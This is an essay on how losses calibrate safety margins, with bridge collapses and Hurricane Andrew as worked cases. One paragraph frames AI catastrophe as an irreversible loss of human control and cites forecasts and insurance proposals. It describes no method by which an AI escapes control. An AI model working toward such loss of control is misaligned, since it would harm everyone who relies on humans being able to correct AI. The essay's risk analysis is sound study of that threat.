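# How past losses set safety margins for unknown hazards, and whether AI catastrophe can have such a margin

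## Margins for unknown hazards and how losses are said to set them

A safety margin is an allowance beyond the calculated need. Engineers build beams stronger than the expected load requires, project managers reserve money for work that nobody has itemised, and insurers charge more than the losses they expect to pay. Part of this allowance covers ordinary errors, such as slightly weak steel. The rest covers failures that the designer or underwriter never thought of, or thought of and dismissed.

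A margin for unknown hazards is hard to size because whoever sets it can't list everything it must cover. One explanation of how people set such margins anyway is that they guessed, suffered losses that exceeded the guess, worked out why, and guessed again with more room. If margins became reasonable that way, then a hazard that has never caused a loss has no reasonable margin yet, and catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) would be such a hazard. But the explanation could be wrong, or could hold only for some industries.

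### Safety factors, reserves and loadings

The safety factor is the ratio of the load a structure must survive to the largest load its designers expect it to meet. Raju, Stadler and colleagues (2012) set out the aerospace version in the NASA document *White Paper on Factors of Safety*. Engineers multiply the largest expected load, called the limit load, by the safety factor to get the ultimate load, which the part must carry without breaking. If a bracket will carry at most 100,000 pounds in flight, the designer applies NASA's standard factor of 1.4 for metal structures and sizes it for 140,000. If the finished bracket can hold 161,000, aerospace engineers say it has a "margin of safety" of 0.15, a narrower use of "margin" that here means it can hold 15 percent more than the ultimate load. Many textbooks outside aerospace divide strength by expected load instead, which gives the same bracket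 a safety factor of 1.61.

Each factor of safety applies to one way of breaking. In *Factors of safety*, the pseudonymous structural engineer Dr. Drang (2025) points out that a rope with a weight on it has essentially one way to break, while a beam has at least four. In a 1985 book excerpted in Novel Investor's notes on *To Engineer is Human*, the civil engineer Henry Petroski gives the example of the Washington Monument, which has a factor of 9 against crushing the stone at its base and 9 against toppling in the wind, but only 3.5 against cracking in the wind.

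A reserve is money set aside for losses not yet paid or identified. If a project manager has $400 million of itemised work and holds another $100 million for anything the list omits, the reserve is 25% of the itemised cost. Insurers also hold reserves for claims not yet filed.

The loading is the part of an insurance premium above the expected loss. Suppose an insurer estimates that a house has a 1 in 200 chance each year of suffering $300,000 of damage. The expected loss is $1,500, so if the insurer charges $2,100, the loading is $600. That $600 pays for staff and profit, and it also protects the insurer if the estimate is too low. If the true chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $3,000, and the insurer loses an average of $900 a year on the policy before staff costs.

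Margins can also be set on probabilities. An agency willing to accept 1 chance in 100 of losing a crew might insist that the calculated chance be no more than 1 in 300, leaving two-thirds of the tolerated risk for whatever the calculation omitted. The margin ratio is the omitted risk divided by the calculated risk, here 2. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, point out that space programmes routinely had to carry margins on cost, schedule and mass, while policy in the space and nuclear sectors required none on the calculated probability of an accident. They regard this omission as equivalent to assuming that the risks missing from the calculation are small.

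### Unknown and underappreciated hazards

Benjamin and colleagues distinguish two kinds of hazard that a calculation can miss. An unknown hazard is a way of failing that no one had listed when they set the margin. The welded cargo ships of the Second World War are a standard case. Riveted construction had stopped cracks from spreading, but welded construction let them spread, and some ships broke up. An underappreciated hazard is one that people had listed but judged much less likely or less severe than it was. Benjamin and colleagues put both fatal Space Shuttle accidents in this category because engineers already knew about the seals that failed on Challenger and the foam that struck Columbia.

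The same distinction applies to human error. Analysts can list an operator skipping a step as a possible error, even if they get the probability badly wrong, but an action nobody imagined usually falls outside the analysis.

Better data can correct the estimated probability of a listed hazard. For an unlisted hazard there is no estimate to correct, so the allowance has to be general, and it is not obvious that a safety factor is general enough. Raju and colleagues say that engineers do not design the factor to cover uncertain external loads, major variation in materials, or poor understanding of how the part might fail. However, Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, consider safety factors indispensable for dangers to which no one can assign a meaningful probability.

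Spare strength helps against an overload whatever its source, so a bridge built for twice its traffic will also survive some loads that its designer never imagined. But it protects only against failures caused by too little strength. Thicker steel would not have saved NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter, which was lost in 1999 because software mixed metric and imperial units.

### The failure feedback account

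The historical explanation, which can go by the name of failure feedback, has five steps:

1. Designers or underwriters guess a margin, usually starting from whatever came before.
2. A loss exceeds it.
3. Investigators find the cause.
4. Someone raises the margin, or rewrites the rule that allowed the loss.
5. A long run of success makes the margin look wasteful, and people trim it.

Petroski writes that after a structure fails, engineers use a larger factor of safety in similar structures. When a type of structure becomes familiar and stops failing in unexplained ways, they come to see it as overdesigned, and code writers agree to lower the factor. He concludes that this pattern can produce cycles of failures.

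The fifth step changes the meaning of the account, which reads as a story of learning if it stops at the fourth. A margin is calibrated when outcomes exceed it about as often as its designers intended. If engineers raise a safety factor after every collapse and lower it after every quiet decade, people may feel sure of it only just after a collapse. So a margin that rose after a loss did not necessarily rise to the right level.

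A larger margin is not always the right fix. Petroski, writing in American Scientist (2004), quotes two researchers on bridge collapses, Paul Sibly and A. C. Walker, who held that the designers had provided all the strength their methods called for. The bridges fell because of a type of behaviour that the methods left out, after engineers had forgotten where those methods stopped being valid. A larger margin might have delayed the collapses, but the correction was to add the new behaviour to the hazards that designers check.

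### What the cycle needs in order to calibrate anything

Losses can set margins for unknown hazards only if five conditions hold. Losses must be frequent enough and survivable, and investigators must be able to trace them to a cause. Later exposure (the flights, policies or years of operation in which a failure could occur) must resemble earlier exposure. Somebody must also be able to impose the revised margin.

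Ordinary buildings provide fewer failures to learn from than one might guess. *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering* observes that most structures never collapse, so engineers generally do not know how much strength they have in reserve. Pipe networks and spillways are different, because people can watch them perform. When failures are meant to be rare, even a margin that is far too small may produce few losses. If an industry runs 100 trials a year and intends a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a margin that allows ten times that rate will produce only about one loss a decade.

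A loss counts as survivable if someone is left to learn from it, even if the victim is not. In January 1919 a molasses tank in Boston burst and killed 21 people, and the court proceedings that followed set legal precedents that still stand. When a storm bankrupts an insurer, its competitors can learn from the failure. A loss is not survivable in this sense if it leaves no one who could revise the margin.

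The Boston tank also shows why the cause of a failure matters. The owner had specified a safety factor of 3. Chad Morrison, an engineer writing for ASCE, the American Society of Civil Engineers, explains that the real factor was about 1.8 because the fabricator used thinner plate than specified, owing to wartime demand for steel. Nobody had checked the plates, and the owner had dismissed complaints about a tank that leaked and creaked for three years. Someone who knew only the specification would have concluded instead that a factor of 3 was too low. Investigators can also get the cause wrong. In 1849 a British commission on iron bridges attributed fatigue failures to "crystallization" of the metal through vibration.

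A margin that worked under one set of conditions carries over only to similar conditions. Raju and colleagues consider NASA's safety factor of 1.4 applicable where engineers have characterised the materials well, understand how loads travel through the structure, and use standard manufacturing processes. Benjamin and colleagues count scaling a proven design beyond existing experience among the main sources of unknown and underappreciated risk. They also list fine-tuning a successful design until it breaks.

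NASA's budget history suggests that losses correct a margin only if someone imposes the revision. The agency's cost overruns are frequent and public, and it survives them. The estimated cost of the James Webb Space Telescope rose from $2.5 billion in 1996 to $9.1 billion in 2013, in roughly constant dollars, so only a reserve of more than two and a half times the original estimate would have covered the growth. Yet when researchers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory analysed 34 missions, they found that the accuracy of cost reserves had not improved in 20 years. Benjamin and colleagues report several explanations, including a culture of optimism and unstable funding. Plausibly, nobody had both the authority and the motive to make the next estimate match the last overrun. If so, frequent losses are not enough to correct a margin, and this is probably the best single piece of evidence against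 a simple version of the feedback account.

Insurers have a related checklist. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) takes its version from Berliner, whose 1982 criteria include the randomness of losses, their average size, the largest possible loss and the exposure. These criteria overlap with frequency and survivability. But Berliner was asking whether a company can sell cover at all, and a company can do so for years at the wrong price.

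### Other ways a margin might get its size

Failure feedback has rivals, and each leaves a different trace in the record.

The simplest explanation for a margin's size is convention. Somebody picks a number for a reason that made sense at the time, and later engineers keep it because everyone else does. Raju and colleagues themselves call the 1.5 safety factor that aircraft designers have used since the 1930s "arbitrary". If a margin is set by convention, it should stay the same after accidents and after decades without them.

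The margin may instead depend on cost. Petroski notes that engineers could make bridges ten times stronger, but at a price society would not pay. *Reliability based structural design* reports that the international standard ISO 2394 calls for structures that suit their use "in an economic way", and a research project at the Technical University of Munich, *Structural design code of the 21th century*, is looking for the optimal trade-off between material and safety. The consequences of failure matter too, since people tolerate pencil leads that snap but would not tolerate tyres that burst as often. If so, one would expect the margin to follow prices and stakes, whether or not a loss had occurred. The Munich project also looks at "hidden safety", the extra strength that comes from conservative simplifications in the codes, so the stated margin may be smaller than the true one.

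Bargaining is harder to see from outside. After the Columbia accident, investigators reported that the metal in the rings joining the Shuttle's boosters to its fuel tank was weaker than the design required, and they told NASA to reinstate a safety factor of 1.4. Raju and colleagues then audited four NASA projects. Most hardware met 1.4, but some had waivers, whose technical justifications the auditors judged necessary but not sufficient. They recommended that NASA stop using one waiver on reusable hardware as a precedent for the next, and that projects openly record any reduction in the factor as a waiver rather than just relax the requirement. If bargaining sets margins, the factor on paper can stay the same while the effective factor drifts towards whatever fits the schedule.

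Engineers can use physical testing to size a margin without waiting for an accident. From the 1960s onward, structural engineers began to measure how much loads and strengths vary, and they replaced the single safety factor with separate factors for each. For an office floor, they now typically multiply the weight of the structure by 1.2 and the weight of people and furniture by 1.6, then count on only 90% of a steel beam's calculated bending strength. If the floor weighs 60 pounds per square foot and the code assumes another 50 for people and furniture, the beam needs a calculated strength equivalent to 169 pounds per square foot, about 1.5 times the expected load of 110. Because these factors are based on measurements, they should change when the measurements do.

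Testing to destruction is in a sense deliberate failure feedback, with losses that are cheap, survivable and easy to trace. But testers mostly break things in ways they have thought of. Benjamin and colleagues note that tests of separate subsystems tend to miss the complicated interactions behind accidents like the Shuttle's. Tests of the whole vehicle in flight conditions could reveal those interactions, but it would cost too much to run enough of them to establish a low probability of failure.

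The remaining justification for a margin is its record of success, or as Dr. Drang puts it, "we've been doing it this way for years, and it's worked". Where this account holds, confidence in a margin grows as exposure accumulates without failure, even if no loss has ever exceeded the margin.

### What a clean record proves

A record with no failures puts an upper bound on the failure rate, at a given level of confidence. If every trial has the same chance p of failure and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials in a row without failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance is 5%. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the bound is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this formula to surgeons for series of more than 30 cases.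 A surgeon who has done 50 operations without a disaster can rule out only a disaster rate above 6%, at 95% confidence.

Supporting a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. A single machine that runs once a week would need 577 years to complete them, and a hundred machines of the same kind would need less than six. The true rate may be far lower than this bound, but a record without failures is not enough to show that it is.

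People usually start with a prior, an estimate of the failure rate formed before the trials. The beta distribution is a convenient way to represent this prior and calculate how quickly exposure overrides it. It has two parameters, a and b, and a mean of a/(a + b), which becomes a/(a + b + n) after n trials without a failure. Suppose a pessimist starts from Beta(0.1, 9.9), with a mean failure rate of 1%, and an optimist from Beta(0.1, 999.9), with a mean of 0.01%.

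| Failure-free trials | Pessimist's mean | Optimist's mean | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% | 100 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 0.0099% | about 50 |
| 100 | 0.091% | 0.0091% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.0099% | 0.005% | about 2 |
| 10,000 | 0.0010% | 0.0009% | 1.1 |

The sum a + b acts like a number of trials already observed, ten for the pessimist and a thousand for the optimist. Exposure outweighs a prior once it is much larger than that sum. After ten trials the two estimates still differ about fiftyfold, so an insurer who asked both for a price would get very different answers. After a thousand they differ by a factor of two, which most loadings could absorb. With no trials, the allowance is the prior, so any dispute about the allowance is about where the prior came from.

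One accident can provide strong evidence about whether the pessimist or the optimist is right, much faster than clean trials can. A loss on the first trial is a hundred times as probable on the pessimist's view as on the optimist's. The feedback account is right about this, but the inference also assumes that every trial has the same p. If the machine changes between trials, the old runs count for less, and the formula doesn't show how much less.

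AI catastrophe is a hard case on nearly all of these points. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) defines it as an irreversible loss of human control, so a catastrophe might leave no one to revise the margin. The paper treats the danger as a rate that rises as models become more capable, so past exposure might not resemble future exposure. As an example, it uses a 75% chance of catastrophe over a full-speed takeoff, a figure from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. According to the paper, nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard. Other papers look for substitutes. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) draws on past disasters in other fields for organisational errors that AI developers may repeat, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues for compulsory insurance, so that insurers would enforce minimum safeguards. Can anyone calibrate a margin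 for unforeseen AI catastrophe without suffering the kind of losses that, on the feedback account, calibrated other margins? If not, can near-misses, or the accident records of bridges, aircraft and reactors, stand in for those losses?

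## Long-span bridges: margins cut after success and restored after collapse

If repeated losses set margins, large bridges should show it, because their collapses are public and usually lead to an inquiry. In 1977 Paul Sibly and A. C. Walker published a study of 143 structural accidents. According to the forensic engineer Sean Brady, they saw the same sequence in a few large metal bridges: the Dee in 1847, the Tay in 1879, Quebec in 1907, Tacoma Narrows in 1940, and a group of steel box girders around 1970. Each belonged to a type that engineers had accepted and built successfully for years.

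### The Dee and the Tay

Foundries in the 1840s rarely cast iron beams longer than about 30 feet. To cross wider gaps, railway engineers joined beams end to end and added wrought-iron ties as a precaution. The longest bridge of this type, with spans of almost 100 feet, crossed the River Dee on the Chester and Holyhead Railway. The inspector who passed it in 1846 disliked the design. According to James Sutherland, whom Petroski quotes in American Scientist, the inspector virtually admitted approving it because so many bridges like it had apparently succeeded. The bridge collapsed the next year, just after workers had added a load of gravel to the roadbed.

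Brady explains that the ties, which designers had regarded as reserve strength, compressed and bent the cast-iron beams, which buckled sideways, so a precaution had helped to cause the failure. According to the Geophysical Institute's *Bridge into Troubled Waters*, the engineer, Robert Stephenson, changed to pure trusses rather than simply making the beams thicker. Trusses are frameworks of connected bars that resist twisting far better, and other engineers took up the design.

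Thomas Bouch's railway truss bridge over the Firth of Tay in Scotland opened in 1878. It was the longest bridge in the world, although none of its spans exceeded what engineers had already built. During a storm in December 1879, its highest girders fell into the river with a train and 75 passengers.

The court of inquiry blamed cross-bracing too weak to withstand the gale. According to *Wind Theory*, on Tom Martin's Tay Bridge Disaster Web Pages, Bouch had taken advice on wind pressure and used the lowest figure anyone gave him, 10 pounds per square foot, when French and American engineers allowed 40 to 50. Two members of the inquiry reported that the Board of Trade, which inspected railways, had no requirement on wind pressure and that engineers had no settled practice either. They recommended that the Board establish rules, according to the Open University's *Conclusion of the BoT enquiry*.

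Engineers then adopted 56 pounds per square foot and used it for Scotland's next major crossing, the Forth Bridge. Its designers, John Fowler and Benjamin Baker, also had to keep the stress in the steel below one-quarter of its tensile strength, and Parliament told the Board of Trade to inspect the work at every stage. This seems to fit the feedback account.

Bouch's low wind figure may not have been the main problem, though. Petroski thinks the wind that night could have been about five times what Bouch assumed, but Baker examined exposed structures nearby and concluded that the pressure could not have exceeded 15 pounds, as the Open University recounts. Engineers at the time normally used a safety factor of 4 to 5, according to Martin in *Tom Martin's Tay Bridge Disaster Web Pages*. If Baker was right, the load was at most one and a half times what Bouch assumed, and bracing that really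 had that safety factor should have survived it.

The ironwork did not have that strength. The lugs, cast projections that held the ties, were much weaker than expected because stress concentrates around bolt holes, which engineers apparently did not yet understand. Repeated swaying had also loosened the braces. Raising the assumed wind pressure more than fivefold gave later bridges spare strength to cover weaknesses like these, including ones nobody had identified. But it was an expensive way to deal with a badly shaped casting, which a test of the lugs could have exposed.

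### Quebec

The Forth Bridge was a cantilever, with arms extending from the piers to carry a shorter span between them. Its success led engineers elsewhere to choose the same form for heavy railway bridges. For the St. Lawrence crossing near Quebec, the consulting engineer Theodore Cooper lengthened the main span from 1,600 to 1,800 feet, 90 feet longer than the Forth's. He also reduced two of the bridge's safety margins.

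One was the allowance for wind. Griggs, in *Quebec Bridge, The First Failure, 1907*, reports that it was cut from the 56 pounds per square foot used for the Forth Bridge to 30. The royal commission that investigated the collapse gives a lower figure for the original specification, but agrees that Cooper reduced it. An allowance adopted after the Tay Bridge collapse had therefore shrunk within 25 years. The reduction did not cause the Quebec collapse, as the wind that day was so light that the commissioners left it out of their calculations.

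The other cut, to the margin on the steel, mattered more. Engineers set a maximum for the stress in a bridge, the force on each square inch of metal, so raising that maximum reduces the margin. The table combines Griggs's figure for usual practice with figures from the Royal Commission's *A Comparison of the Design for Certain Chords of the Quebec Bridge* (1908) and its appendices. The elastic limit is the stress beyond which steel no longer springs back to its original shape.

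| Quantity | Pounds per square inch |
|---|---|
| Usual permitted stress | 16,000 |
| Cooper's limit for ordinary loads | 21,000 |
| Cooper's limit for extreme loads | 24,000 |
| Elastic limit Cooper apparently assumed | 32,000 |
| Elastic limit the commission thought possible for the built-up plates | about 27,000 |
| Highest breaking strength the commission thought safe to expect in the main compression members | 32,000 |

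The commissioners believed the limit for ordinary loads was "without precedent in the history of bridge engineering". Under extreme loads the compression members would have had only a third more strength than they needed. The bridge was also heavier than planned, because the designers had not updated its estimated weight when the span grew. Engineers Ireland's *The Quebec Bridge Collapse* puts the excess at 18 percent. Cooper estimated that the extra weight raised the stresses by 7 percent, while the commission estimated nearly 10 percent. A 10 percent increase would raise a stress of 24,000 pounds per square inch to 26,400, almost the stress at which the plates might have begun to deform permanently.

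Earlier success had made these stresses seem reasonable. Older engineers had put less stress on steel in compression than in tension, because a long member can buckle before the steel reaches its full strength. Their successors used the same limit for both, and the commission acknowledged that this had been completely successful. But it said this was because ordinary bridges rarely stressed their steel much above half its elastic limit. The record came from lightly loaded columns, so it was weak evidence for the heavily loaded ones Cooper was designing. NASA managers later drew a similarly broad conclusion from the seals that had held on flights before Challenger.

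The bridge failed at its lower chords, the huge compression members along the bottom. Each chord had four ribs joined by diagonal bars that were too weak to make the ribs act as one. The clauses on such bars came from practice on small bridges. The designers could have checked their theories on a testing machine but did not.

The Royal Commission's *Quebec Bridge Inquiry Report* (1908) describes how R. C. Douglas, the Canadian government's bridge engineer, criticised the proposed stresses in 1903. His superior sided with Cooper, and Douglas lost all authority over the project. When the superior proposed hiring another engineer to check the drawings, Cooper protested that this would make him a subordinate. The margin was therefore cut partly out of deference to Cooper's reputation, which the commission considered well earned.

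In August 1907 an inspector found that one rib had gone from three-quarters of an inch out of line to two and a quarter inches in just over a week. On 29 August the unfinished bridge collapsed, killing 75 of the 86 workers on it.

The commission recommended that no compression member in a great public structure carry more than half its breaking strength. It estimated that strength at 32,000 pounds per square inch, which gives a limit of 16,000, the usual figure before Cooper raised it. The government also set up a properly funded board of engineers, which made a second design independently of the contractor's and tested compression members at quarter scale. Griggs reports in *Quebec Bridge Failure #2, 1916* that a steel casting in the supports of the new 5,000-ton centre span broke while crews were lifting the span into place, and 13 more men died. The Engineering Record, a trade journal,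 argued that the castings should have had larger safety factors. The builders had not neglected the lesson of 1907, but it was about compression members rather than castings. Crews completed the bridge in 1917.

Better knowledge can justify a smaller margin. Engineers Ireland notes that Cooper's stresses were up to 9 percent above modern American limits, which implies that those limits now reach about 22,000 pounds per square inch, far above the old 16,000. Today's engineers have research on steel columns that no one had done when Cooper reduced the margin. The commission had expected better knowledge to allow lighter bridges.

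### Tacoma Narrows and the loads a factor multiplies

Suspension bridges then became the usual choice for the longest spans. Their early record was poor, and John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, had studied the failures and concluded that wind was the greatest danger. His remedies were heavy decks that did not move easily, stiffening trusses and steadying cables (NASA, 2013).

These worked so well that later engineers forgot what they were for. Sibly and Walker write that by the 1900s aerodynamic failure "seemed very remote and probably did not feature in the designer's thinking". Designers in the 1930s regarded Roebling's diagonal cables as redundant and made decks shallower and narrower. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State was 72 times as long as it was wide, more than twice the ratio of the George Washington Bridge in New York. Its deck weighed less than 6,000 pounds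 per foot, compared with 31,000 for the George Washington. Other slender bridges had already begun to move in the wind, and engineers had added cables to some of them without agreeing on where the cables should go. In 1940 the Tacoma Narrows Bridge broke apart in a 42-mile-per-hour wind.

That wind was not strong. The Quebec commissioners estimated that a 25-mile-per-hour wind exerts a pressure of about 2 pounds per square foot. Pressure rises with the square of speed, so a 42-mile-per-hour wind exerts about 5.6 pounds per square foot, a tenth of what the Forth Bridge's designers allowed for. A larger safety factor against steady wind pressure would have added strength against a load that was already small.

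In its simplest form, a static design check requires

strength ≥ F × (own weight + traffic + steady wind),

where F is the safety factor. The oscillation caused by wind acting on a moving deck does not appear in the brackets. Raising F from 2 to 4 doubles the allowance for everything listed, but four times nothing is still nothing.

Spare strength might still help by accident, since a stronger bridge can swing further before it breaks. But if the wind adds more energy in each swing than friction removes, the swings keep growing. If they grow by 10 percent a cycle, doubling the size of swing that the bridge can survive gives it about seven more cycles (ln 2 / ln 1.1), or about 36 seconds at five seconds a cycle. Real oscillations can level off before anything breaks, so this is only a rough estimate, but it shows why the remedy had to prevent the growth. Extra steel could have done so by making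 the deck heavier or stiffer, as in Roebling's designs, but a designer could meet a general safety factor on strength without doing either.

Investigators concluded that the Tacoma Narrows Bridge had followed the accepted practice of its day. Engineers rebuilt it with stiffening trusses, and the profession began serious research into how long, slender structures behave in wind.

### The box girders and what the collapses changed

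With suspension bridges under suspicion, the steel box girder, a hollow beam made of thin welded plates, looked like the conservative option. In 1970 two box-girder bridges collapsed during construction, at Milford Haven in Wales and at West Gate in Melbourne. The plates had buckled because they were slightly out of shape and because welding had left stresses in the metal. In Britain a committee led by the physicist Alec Merrison then wrote design and workmanship rules that required engineers to allow for both.

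Only the Tay and Quebec collapses clearly led engineers to raise a numerical requirement. Engineers also began checking wind on railway bridges after the Tay and the behaviour of very large columns after Quebec, both of which they had neglected. After the Dee collapse they changed the type of bridge they built. After Tacoma Narrows and the box-girder failures they added a type of failure that designers must consider.

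These collapses weaken the feedback account as an explanation of margins for unknown hazards. Each collapse revealed one hazard, which designers could then calculate and set a specific margin against. But they could not learn from it how large a general allowance to keep for hazards they had not yet identified. A safety factor of any ordinary size would have done little against wind-driven oscillation, and testing the lugs might have been enough to save the Tay Bridge.

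### The thirty-year interval

The five episodes came 32, 28, 33 and about 30 years apart. Sibly and Walker offered this regularity as "a point for discussion" and suggested that 30 years might be long enough for a communication gap to open between successive generations of engineers.

*Historic Bridge Failures and Caveats for Future Designs* (2012) lists the trends that Sibly found before the collapses: longer spans, more slender designs, more confidence in analysis, or smaller safety factors. These trends can make an effect that hardly mattered in small bridges dominate in large ones. Self-weight is the simplest example. If an engineer doubles every dimension of a bridge, its weight rises eightfold but the cross-section of its members only fourfold, so the stress from its own weight doubles. A bridge that uses a tenth of its strength to hold itself up would use all of it at ten times the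 size. Galileo opened his *Two New Sciences* with ships and obelisks that broke after builders scaled up smaller successful ones.

The mechanism is plausible, but the roughly 30-year interval between collapses is weaker evidence for it than it looks. Suppose the 143 accidents were scattered at random over the 130 years from 1847 to 1977, and one in ten was dramatic enough to count. Any six-year window would then have about a 48 percent chance of containing at least one such collapse. Starting from one collapse, the chance of finding four more, each 28 to 33 years after the last, would be about 1 in 20. If one accident in five counted, that chance would be nearly 30 percent. Gaps of 20 or 40 years would have looked just as striking, and the researchers chose the events in hindsight.

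The list of trends is also easy to satisfy, because any one of the four is enough and in a growing industry somebody is nearly always building a longer span. Even so, the Tay Bridge fits the idea of overextended spans poorly, since its individual spans were within existing experience.

Petroski tested the pattern in 1993 by predicting that the next major failure would come around 2000 and would probably involve a cable-stayed bridge, in which straight cables run from the towers directly to the deck. Engineers had originally intended the type for spans of up to 1,200 feet, but by the 1990s spans were approaching 3,000 feet. The cables of many such bridges were vibrating unexpectedly, and those of China's Dong Ting Lake Bridge swung by as much as 4 feet.

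By late 2004 no completed cable-stayed bridge had suffered a catastrophic collapse. Petroski pointed instead to two footbridges that had closed because they swayed, the Passerelle Solferino in Paris in 1999 and the Millennium Bridge in London in 2000. Writing for the American Institute of Steel Construction in 2006, he suggested that the London closure could be interpreted as a major bridge failure. He also allowed that the real failure might be late, and still considered the cable-stayed bridge a candidate for about 2030. The magazine Discover suggested another match, the 2007 collapse of the I-35W bridge in Minneapolis, which came "only seven years late". Brady reports that Petroski excluded that collapse because its cause was undersized connecting plates and not a new kind of behaviour.

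The forecast is hard to refute if a swaying footbridge can fulfil it. Counting alarming movement as failure also undermines the earlier 30-year pattern, because by that standard failures came much more often. Crowds made the Auckland Harbour Bridge sway in 1975 and the Golden Gate Bridge in 1987. Petroski's original forecast was wrong about both the type of bridge and the kind of event.

The footbridges are nevertheless good evidence for Sibly and Walker's mechanism. Designers had allowed for the vertical force of footsteps but not for the smaller sideways force, which alternates at half the frequency. Once the deck began to move, people fell into step to keep their balance, and this increased the movement. Before the Paris bridge opened, engineers had 150 people dance on it to test for vibration, but it still swayed on its first day. Engineers discovered the missing load without a collapse,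 and the London bridge reopened in 2002 after a retrofit cured the swaying.

Something similar may explain why the cable-stayed bridges stood. Engineers noticed the vibrations, tied cables together and installed dampers, devices that absorb the energy of the motion. Petroski worried that this made them confident they could fix any new problem after construction, even without fully understanding its cause. The absence of collapses is consistent both with the fixes having worked and with Petroski's concern.

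To find out whether thinner margins led to more collapses, researchers would need the safety factors of comparable bridges that stood as well as those that fell. Sibly and Walker started from accidents, as did *Analysis of Structural Failures* (Blockley, 1977), which rated 23 major accidents and one existing structure and found human error of one kind or another to be the dominant cause. Such studies can identify what went wrong, but they cannot show how often the same choices did no harm. They are also poor at detecting margins that are too large. Petroski cites Alfred Pugsley, an authority on suspension bridges, for the argument that engineers who never had a failure would be wasting resources that society could use elsewhere. *Learning from 15 Failures* proposes a databank of accidents and near-misses so that engineers could estimate how often each type occurs. To turn the number of collapses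 into a rate, they would also need a count of the bridges in service.

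## Hurricane Andrew: insurers revise the price of catastrophe

When Hurricane Andrew struck southern Florida on 24 August 1992, it cost insurers more than twice what the industry had considered its worst case. Insurers underestimated the possible loss despite having records that bridge engineers lack. They know how many buildings they cover and what they paid after each storm, which should help them learn from losses.

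### A worst case of $7 billion

Before Andrew, insurers and reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) estimated their possible hurricane losses from the premiums they collected, as Karen Clark recalls in PropertyCasualty360's *Are Insurers Prepared for Hurricane Andrew II* (2016). Clark worked at AIR, which by then had been simulating hurricanes on computers for five years. Reinsurers often had only state totals and did not know where the insured buildings stood. County figures would have seemed "crazy granular", a specialist at the broker Aon says in Business Insurance's *Deadly windstorm Hurricane Andrew* (2022).

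Premiums are a poor guide to the worst case after a period with few storms. Insurers have paid few storm claims, so the part of the premium meant for storms tends to be low, and a worst case scaled up from it will be low too. Before Andrew, no major hurricane had made landfall in Florida for 17 years, according to AIR Worldwide's *25 Years Later*, while the value of coastal property had soared. Hurricane Hugo's strongest winds hit a thinly populated stretch of South Carolina in 1989, and the storm cost insurers only $4.2 billion. Clark thinks it made them more complacent. After Hugo, the industry put its probable maximum loss from a hurricane anywhere on the coast at $7 billion. The Insurance Research Council, an industry body, used the same figure for each of the two hypothetical hurricanes whose effects it studied.

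Earlier losses suggested a higher figure. Keykhah puts the cost of the region's previous major windstorm, Hurricane Betsy in 1965, at about $3 billion in 1992 dollars, which accounts for inflation but not for later construction. Froot and O'Connell (1999), in *The Pricing of U.S. Catastrophe Reinsurance*, use data adjusted for both and report that the damage from an event of a given size grew by an average of 5 percent a year after inflation. Over the 27 years to 1992, that rate multiplies Betsy's cost by 3.7, to about $11 billion. This estimate is rough because the 5 percent is a national average, but it is well above $7 billion. The hazard of a hurricane near Miami was therefore known but underestimated.

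AIR's model had projected losses of more than $30 billion if a major hurricane struck Miami, and few people believed it. As Andrew came ashore, the firm projected more than $13 billion, while the industry expected $4 billion to $5 billion, according to Claims Journal's *Can the Florida Insurance Market Withstand a $100B Repeat of Hurricane Andrew?* (2022). Insurers took more than six months to realise how much they would pay. The final insured loss was $15.5 billion, including $15 billion in Florida. Clark estimates that a track closer to downtown Miami could have cost $60 billion.

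Eleven insurers failed after Hurricane Andrew, according to *Catastrophe Risk* (2005), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's auditor. Claims Journal lists eight failures in 1992 and three in 1993. Fortune's *A New Way to Bet on Disasters* (1997) counts twelve, with $400 million in unpaid claims. Official counts leave out insurers that would have failed without help from a parent company. State Farm Fire & Casualty, the country's largest home insurer, lost $4 billion and survived only because its parent put in emergency capital.

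### What goes into a premium

Insurers commonly size the loading by one of two rules. The first sets it at a multiple k of the standard deviation σ, which measures how widely the loss varies from year to year, so that

premium = expected loss + k × σ.

The second starts from capital, the money an insurer must have on hand to pay a large claim. The loading is r × C, where C is the capital tied up and r is the return investors demand beyond what the money earns in safe assets. Rare, severe events tie up a lot of capital, and GAO gives this as a reason reinsurers charge more for them.

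A contract of the kind Froot and O'Connell studied might require a reinsurer to pay an insurer's losses above $200 million from a single storm, up to a maximum payment of $100 million. If, for simplicity, the reinsurer has a 1 percent chance each year of paying the full $100 million and otherwise pays nothing, its expected loss is $1 million. The standard deviation is 100 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about $10 million, so with k = 0.2 the loading is $2 million and the premium is $3 million. The capital rule gives the same premium if the reinsurer holds $100 million against the contract and investors want an extra 2 percent.

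At that price the reinsurer at least breaks even on average as long as the true chance is no more than 3 percent, so the loading covers a threefold underestimate. Suppose the reinsurer raises its estimate to 2 percent after a hurricane. The expected loss doubles, the standard deviation rises to $14 million, and the same rule gives a premium of $4.8 million.

Suppose instead that the hurricane doesn't change the reinsurer's 1 percent estimate, but paying claims leaves it short of capital. It raises k from 0.2 to 0.38 because it can't afford to risk what it has left.

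| | Believed chance | Expected loss | Loading | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the storm | 1% | $1.0m | $2.0m | $3.0m |
| Reinsurer revises the risk | 2% | $2.0m | $2.8m | $4.8m |
| Reinsurer runs short of capital | 1% | $1.0m | $3.8m | $4.8m |

A buyer sees the same 60 percent increase from both reinsurers, but only one of them has improved its estimate of hurricane risk.

### Models, deductibles and new capital

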